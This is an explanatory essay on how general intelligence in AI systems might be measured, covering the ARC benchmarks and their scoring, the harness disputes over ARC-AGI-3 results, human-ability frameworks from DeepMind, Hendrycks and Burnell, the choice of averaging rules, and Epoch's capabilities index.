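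A deeper objection is that a measure over all environments may have little bearing on the world people care about. Legg and Veness found that the shortest programs they sampled produced dull environments, and that many of those with about 30 symbols seemed "incomprehensible". An environment resembling human work would need a far longer program, so it would have almost no weight. Even if someone could fit chess and a competent opponent into 1,000 bits, the game would have a weight of about 10^−301. An environment containing the laws, customs and clients that the office system deals with would have even less.

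Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that a test doesn't have to contain the tasks we care about. They did not expect a random generator to produce draughts, but IQ tests don't include draughts either, and psychologists still use those tests to infer how people will do at other tasks. But that inference relies on long experience with people and, as with chess, may fail for machines. To justify it for machines, researchers would have to show that systems that score highly in random environments also do well at ordinary tasks. The Algorithmic IQ experiments did not test this.

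A randomly generated environment will also almost never contain another intelligent agent, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested adding agents of similar ability to some environments. They cited a study in which young children and chimpanzees had similar skills for dealing with physical objects, but the children were much better at dealing with others.

As a more thorough solution, Legg and Veness considered building a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that tasks would appear in the test about as often as they do in life. They thought such a machine would be far harder to develop, and even a moderately complex one might need three-dimensional space and elementary physics. The measure would be more relevant but much less independent of human judgement, because people would have to decide which parts of the world to include and how often they should appear.

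The most influential later proposals accept that loss. François Chollet's efficiency-based definition, for example, uses people as the reference point. Legg also returned to a human yardstick in the Google DeepMind framework he co-wrote in 2026.

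## What does solving an ARC benchmark show?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or enough training examples. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and the amount of experience it needed.

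The ARC benchmarks apply this idea to puzzles and games that people can solve without special training. Leading language models did very badly on each version at first, but by late 2026 AI systems had solved almost all the tasks. This is good evidence that they can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle. As ARC Prize had warned, it doesn't show that they can learn everything a person can.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

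Suppose two people get the same mark in a Portuguese exam. One grew up in Lisbon and the other had three months of lessons. They have the same skill, but the second has given much better evidence of a talent for languages. Chollet wanted a measure that would separate the two.

In simplified form, his formula scores a system that has reached a given level of skill at a task as

difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

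and then averages over a range of tasks. Difficulty here means how far the task departs from what the system has already met. If two systems learn the same task and both start with one unit of relevant knowledge, but one needs three units of experience and the other seven, the first scores twice as high.

Chollet defined these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed. He instead designed his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), so that every test-taker would have as little relevant knowledge and experience as possible.

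Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In the invented puzzle below, R, B and G stand for red, blue and grey squares, and dots mark empty cells.

```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
before  after     before  after     before  after
.B..    ....      R..B    ....      .R..
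....    ....      ....    R...      .B..     ?
....    .B..      G...    G..B      ....
```

The first example suggests that squares move down two rows. The second rules this out, because the red square moves only one row and stops on top of the grey one. A better rule is that squares fall until the floor or another square stops them. In the test, the blue square therefore falls to the bottom row and the red one lands on top of it.

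The examples also fit the rule that blue squares move down two rows and red squares move down one, which would push the test's blue square off the grid. Hardly anyone would consider that rule, because people expect things to fall until something stops them. ARC puzzles avoid language and cultural symbols, but they rely on this sort of "core knowledge", which psychologists find in young children.

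Every ARC puzzle has its own rule. Programmers therefore can't write the rules in advance, and the two to six examples in each puzzle are too few for conventional deep learning, as Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

### How machines solved the grid puzzles

Machines made slow progress on the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

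In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* described this as a surprising jump in the ability to adapt to new tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which share the test's format, but not on the test puzzles themselves.

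ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to solve one, compared with half a minute for the first set. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the private puzzles for $0.20 of computing per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

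The contest entries also show that a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2 without being general. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. Case and Danger wrote a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle.

Higher scores took a lot of engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another component inspects and revises their answers. Frieder had to compress the model heavily to fit the contest's hardware. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so a score like this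 partly reflects the engineer's intelligence.

Models not built for the contest can have a different advantage, which is familiarity with ARC's data. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC's files use those numbers for the colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor this numbering. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model.

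A developer could exploit this without access to the private puzzles. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a model could invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers, and train on the reasoning that worked. The private puzzles would then be mostly familiar to it. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. If so, the models have gained their skill through extensive training on similar puzzles, which is the kind of skill Chollet's definition was meant to exclude.

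### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers wanted each game to be new. To check this, they tested whether one program could solve two games with less than half the code that two separate programs would need. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

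The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half are for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and differ from them by design, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The organisation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some of the people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person could solve them all.

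The scoring rewards learning quickly as well as winning. For each level a system completes, its score is

(human baseline ÷ number of actions the system took)²

with a cap that limits the credit for beating people. The baseline comes from a middle-ranked finisher, such as the third best of five. If that person needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count as actions.

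Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as on which levels it finishes, so it is not the share of games the system can solve. A system that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 8%. A person can also solve many games and score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

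AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to near the maximum in just over five months. The table gives the main results, with the December figures from Faisal. The two columns of scores are for different test software.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
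| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Why the same model got 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. Its researchers read the logs and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

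OpenAI then ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of the criticism. In comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general-purpose settings fair if they were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Companies offer different settings, which makes their scores harder to compare, but he thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

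When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward any notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and uses compaction in long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000. The adapter run cost less partly because the model didn't have to repeat as much of its reasoning.

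Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the two scores came from different harnesses. The objection is right, but the title goes too far, because the harness explains only part of the difference. Astra was far ahead of its predecessor in both setups. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With much the same help as Astra had for its 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games.

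### Is the test of a model or of a whole system?

The best argument for testing models with a plain harness is that a more elaborate one can supply much of the solution. In early trials, ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three of the public games. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a further game. The researchers had built in a strategy that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% was weak evidence of what the model could do with a new game.

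Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that existing Claude models, unmodified, scored 99% on the public games with this harness. At the time, the best official score was still below 10%. The method seems useful well beyond ARC, but the researchers designed it for these games, and it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the model.

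None of this counts against the Provider Adapter, because letting a system remember its own thoughts does not give it a strategy for ARC-AGI-3, and the human testers were allowed to remember theirs. The adapter score is the right one for judging whether some AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people. By that measure Astra could, since it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

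The standard score still measures how well a model copes with forgetting everything after each move, which it could do by taking careful notes, as a person would. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under this handicap and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, even though Astra scored 100% with the adapter. That difference might matter to a buyer choosing a model to run in unfamiliar software, but it should matter less in deciding whether a near-AGI system exists, because the system's developer can supply the memory.

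Testers should therefore treat the model and its general-purpose memory as one system, and exclude anything built with the test in mind. This is close to Chollet's position. The distinction will not always be clear, because the foundation expects commercial models to incorporate the best ideas from specialised harnesses. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, began as an outside technique and later became part of o1. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores with labels, so readers can at least see how much the choice affects the result.

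Neither score covers everything in Chollet's definition. ARC Prize counts actions and leaves out other resources, such as computing. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received a fee averaging roughly $15 a game, plus $5 for each one they solved. The score also doesn't account for experience gained before the test. The private games are meant to make such experience useless, but an outsider can't rule out that a developer trained its model on many invented games. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

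### Can such a benchmark ever confirm AGI?

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, though OpenAI's president said in September that AGI had arrived. It called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and when one benchmark no longer shows a gap, it looks for another that does.

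ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Case and Danger make a similar point about the original puzzles, which they describe as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. They compare ARC to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that became a basic test for image recognition. A system that can't read the digits has poor vision, but one that can might still fail to recognise a dog.

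Such a benchmark can refute a claim of AGI, but for the most part it can't confirm one. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can learn, so a system doesn't meet it if there is even one game that people learn easily and the system can't. If the system learns a thousand games, its ability to learn other skills is still untested.

However, a low score refutes a claim of AGI only after testers have ruled out faults in the test. Missing memory turned out to explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score in July, which someone could have cited as proof that the model was hopeless at learning new games. ARC Prize had run the test for months before OpenAI explained what the harness was discarding.

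A high score can also be evidence for AGI, though not proof, if systems without general ability would struggle to match it. They no longer struggle much on ARC-AGI-2, where contest entrants scored well with modest hardware and specialised designs. Astra's result is stronger evidence, because Astra is a general-purpose model and learned private games without a harness made for them. But specialised systems are catching up here too. Tufa Labs, a research group, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, although the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

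The larger worry is that the search for gaps may never end. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target", so a developer could reasonably ask whether any result would be enough to show AGI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, people can become more confident that a system is AGI if they search hard for such tasks and find none. No single benchmark would confirm that a system is AGI, but good results on a long series of them might make the claim hard to deny.

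That rule is sensible, but the search has to extend beyond what ARC tests. A game that people finish in about eight minutes can't show whether a system would remember a client's instructions six months later. ARC also doesn't test physical work. Failing to find more puzzles that are hard for a system would be strong evidence that it can solve puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it can do a job.

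### What comes after saturation

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The benchmark will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, as subjects for future benchmarks.

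This could be a problem for Chollet's stopping rule. The earlier benchmarks were informative because ordinary people could do the tasks. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that few people have, a system could fail it and still match human ability. The designers could avoid this by asking for small inventions that untrained people can manage, such as a new use for the pieces in an unfamiliar game, and by testing the tasks on the public as before.

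Inventions are also harder to score than games. A game's software can detect a win, but someone has to decide whether an idea is new. OpenAI's incorrect claim about the Erdős problems shows how easily people can mistake an answer from an old paper for a discovery.

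## Can a profile of human abilities serve as the shared map?

A system could finish every ARC game and still forget a client's instructions overnight. To catch gaps like this, some researchers list the main mental abilities people have and rate a system on each one. The resulting profile could show how far a near-AGI system has come and what it lacks. The 2009 roadmap also listed human competences but had no good way to score them.

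Researchers have proposed three schemes for comparing AI systems with human abilities since 2023: a grid of levels, a score out of 100, and a set of percentiles. All three help to show where a system is weak. They are less useful for deciding whether it is AGI, because the answer depends on which people it has to match and how testers combine the scores. Those choices can change the verdict on a near-AGI system, though they hardly matter for a system that is good at everything.

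### DeepMind's grid of levels

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Shane Legg co-wrote, separates a system's performance from its generality, or the range of tasks it covers. Performance has six levels, and generality is either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from September 2023.

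| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
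| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level in 2023, but its mathematics and grasp of facts were still Emerging, so its overall rating was Emerging. Autonomy has a separate scale, because a company may choose not to let a capable system act alone.

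Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists could both use the grid to rate a model as Emerging, and differ only about which level deserves the name AGI. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition behind that claim at the Emerging level and OpenAI's definition at roughly Virtuoso.

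The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Without this rule, a system that knew 50 words of Icelandic would outperform most people at Icelandic. But the rule makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. Most people who can interpret a chest X-ray are medical professionals, and most people who can draft a contract are lawyers. A system that reached the median on most cognitive tasks would therefore match middling professionals in a great many fields, which no person can do. MIRI had noticed the same feature in Nilsson's employment test.

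It is also unclear who counts as having a skill. The median chess player is weak if everyone who knows the rules counts, but much stronger if only tournament players do. The same program could be rated Competent against the first group and Emerging against the second. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

The largest gap is the lack of a task list. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, and left open which tasks should define generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. They wrote that passing a majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share would probably be "a very high percentage".

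The imagined office system's rating depends on what this leaves undecided. The system outperforms the people who now do 60% of paid work, so if the task list came from paid work, it would be at least Competent on a majority of tasks. If the required share were 90%, it would fail. If learning new skills were compulsory, it might not count as general.

Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They argued that eventually any undiscovered failures would be too unusual to matter. This is plausible if many independent critics have been looking for failures, but less so if the developer has chosen most of the tasks. Aguilera Briones adds that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so whoever revises them has a lot of discretion.

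Another criticism is that generality comes in degrees. A system that does two kinds of work and one that does 200 could both be classed as narrow. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this was why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The levels are based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. A system at the fourth level can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains. This scale is better for measuring partial progress, but someone still has to list the domains before anyone can tell whether a system covers most of them.

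### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory based on about a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give many different tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now draw on this theory.

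Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points across the ten, and 100% means AGI. The table shows the points they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
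| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
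| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues published no scores for later models, so their figures stop in 2025 and don't show how the systems of late 2026 would score.

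The definition describes tasks and gives examples, and graders may use whatever tests are best at the time. A developer therefore can't simply train a model on a fixed set of questions. But two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. That works for informed readers with no stake in the answer, but a company and its rival could each publish a total that suited them.

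### Ten faculties and a percentile for each

Burnell and colleagues dropped the single total in the framework they published in March 2026. They thought earlier efforts had missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the number to ten.

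Hendrycks and colleagues had also listed ten abilities. The two lists overlap a good deal but are not the same, although both teams drew on the same science and produced them within five months of each other. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Only the later list, by Burnell and colleagues, has separate entries for attention and metacognition.

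Burnell and colleagues propose an evaluation in three stages. Testers first give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in difficulty and format, and an independent third party should check them. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the adults the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a system might be at the 80th percentile for reasoning and the 15th for learning.

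Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses, while one above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eleven would be above all ten medians. Passing all ten is therefore a higher standard than matching a typical person, though a reasonable one for a machine that is supposed to be general.

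The paper illustrates its method with profiles of three hypothetical systems and does not score a real one. Burnell and colleagues explain that existing benchmarks have large gaps and that many are public, so systems may have been trained on the test questions.

### What the competition produced

To help fill the gaps, Google DeepMind held a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. As Burnell and colleagues announced, it offered $200,000 for tests of the five faculties with the worst coverage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Submissions were open from 17 March to 16 April. The premise, according to one entrant in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), was that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or matching patterns from its training.

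The results came out on 1 June. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that users of the forum Hacker News attacked another winner as obviously AI-generated. The article is an opinion piece on a site about building software without code, and it doesn't examine the disputed entry's tests, which could be good even if an AI wrote them.

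*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by a winner of the executive functions track, describes one entry, Turn Bench, in much more detail. Turn Bench consists of two sets of simple games, each with four variants. In one set, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku labelled building a farm a "critical mistake" because it could no longer be ready in time, but kept building on the grounds that it had to finish what it had started.

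The other set is a simplified Pokémon battle in which the player must learn which creatures are strong against which. One model found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking the inferior ones, and the rules had reversed by the time it committed to its choice.

Failures like these are informative because they suggest what a model is bad at, which a low score on a general benchmark usually doesn't. But Turn Bench had five human testers, who all found the battle games easy. That shows the games are easy for some humans, but five people are too few to place a model on the human distribution, as the framework requires. According to the blog post, scores also depend on how the prompt draws out a model's abilities, and Turn Bench neither closely resembles real work nor shows stable results across a reasonable range of prompts.

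### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Even perfect tests of ten abilities would not settle how to combine the scores. Suppose system A scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth, while system B scores 0.75 in all ten.

| Averaging rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The arithmetic mean adds up the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score across the domains. For system A, the weak domain contributes 10 to that sum, as much as the nine strong domains combined, so the harmonic mean is 10/20.

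System A is ahead under the first rule and behind under the other two. If a contract defined AGI as an average of at least 0.8, A would qualify under the arithmetic mean but fall far short under the harmonic mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that the arithmetic mean used by Hendrycks and colleagues lets excellence in one domain make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati treats all three means as cases of one formula:

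M(p) = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, the harmonic mean when p = −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more a weak domain reduces the result. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

These figures are a useful warning against taking 57% to mean that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, but they depend on an arbitrary choice about how to handle zeros. Both models scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero too. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would give a geometric mean of about 39% and a combined score of about 36%. That would raise the combined score by half, even though nobody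 could measure the difference between a memory score of one millionth and one of 1%.

Fourati also points out that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 (10% to 18%, depending on the version) than the arithmetic mean is. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily coincide. Specialised contest entries have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2, but those scores are not evidence that their abilities were balanced.

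When deciding whether a system is AGI, the lowest score matters most, because a definition that requires every ability is not met if one is missing. The lowest score is a poor guide to progress, however, since it would have stayed at zero while GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

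### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how abilities vary together in people, but they may not vary together in the same way in machines. Psychologists often test working memory by reading out a string of digits and asking the person to repeat it. Someone who scores well can probably keep several things in mind at once, which also helps with reasoning. A language model can have the digits in its input the whole time, so it might repeat 900 of them and still reason badly.

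GPT-5 shows how different an AI's profile can be from a person's. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, which a person would need to learn calculus.

Researchers on all three projects knew about this risk to some extent. Morris and colleagues write that many human tests may lack construct validity for machines, and Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among their main sources of uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies finding that the capabilities of many AI systems correlate strongly with the computing used to train them. Capability indices, which combine results from many benchmarks, rely on similar patterns. These correlations suggest that models trained with more computing tend to be better at many things, but they don't show that a memory test measures memory.

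A better reply is that the profile can serve as a checklist without any theory of how abilities are related. If people can remember yesterday's conversation and a system can't, it lacks something people have, whatever the cause. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this view, since their taxonomy covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

That reply works well for failures but less well for successes. As with the tests based on formulas, a good score may not predict how a system will do on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues admit that this link still needs research. A fairly simple start would be to profile a few dozen models and check whether the profiles predict how well each does at unfamiliar jobs. If planning scores didn't predict success at long projects, the planning test would need replacing, even if it worked well on people.

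The same doubt applies to Fourati's argument for balance. Fourati notes that extremely uneven abilities in people usually go with impairment, and that the weakest component often limits a complex machine. But whether a weakness limits an AI system depends on the task. A model with no memory of last week can translate a letter well, but it can't manage a client's affairs for a year.

### Weights, tools and the well-educated adult

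Equal weights are simple, but hard to justify as a fact about intelligence. If speed and memory storage didn't count, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 67.5%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the score would fall to about 44%. The weights within each ability are also debatable. For example, planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point out of 100.

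Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to emphasise breadth. The choice doesn't affect their definition of AGI, because a system with full marks everywhere scores 100% under any weights. But it does affect claims about how close a system is to AGI, including comparisons between two systems that both fall short.

Outside tools raise a harder problem because they can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. A search engine can make up for unreliable recall of facts. A developer can make up for poor long-term memory by putting months of documents into a model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, but Hendrycks and colleagues think large context windows are too costly and inefficient for work that builds up over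 weeks.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system with its tools, but note that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the result measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They recommend deciding case by case and giving the human participants the same tools.

The two positions are closer than they look. If a workaround did everything that memory does for a person, it would be odd to say the system had no memory, especially for anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do. The complaint about contortions is therefore a prediction that the workaround will fail somewhere. Testers can check this by giving the office system a client in January and seeing in June whether it remembers the client's preferences, drops the ones that have changed, and applies the rest without a reminder. A system that keeps notes might pass, and if it did, its lack of built-in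 memory would matter much less.

Finally, people can change the standard of "a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on their list. A college degree is not enough, and many graduates would presumably fall short. In 2023, Morris and colleagues compared systems with adults skilled at each task, while the 2026 framework, from the same company, uses adults who finished secondary school. Suppose a model translates Portuguese better than four in ten Portuguese speakers. It would fall below the Competent level on the 2023 scale, but in a country where few people know Portuguese, it would outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample.

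A company could lower a vague standard and critics could raise it, but stating the sample of people used for comparison leaves less room for either. If testers also publish each participant's scores and background, the choice of standard matters less, because anyone who prefers to compare the system with graduates or 50-year-olds can recalculate the percentiles without testing it again.

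## What do the measures in common use track?

Human-ability profiles have produced few scores for current systems, so people who follow AI progress mostly use cruder measures. The best known are an index that combines dozens of benchmarks, an estimate of how long a task AI can complete, and tests based on paid work. They mainly track skill at well-specified tasks done on a computer. None samples widely enough to show that a system is general, and the first two are least certain for the strongest systems people argue about most.

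### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around saturation. A test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and the tests that separate today's models were too hard for the old ones. The index links tests through models that took more than one of them, using item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

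expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

In an invented example, an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The formula puts the model 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points harder. An old model that scored 50% on the easy test is therefore 20 points behind a new model that scored 50% on the hard test, even though they never took the same test.

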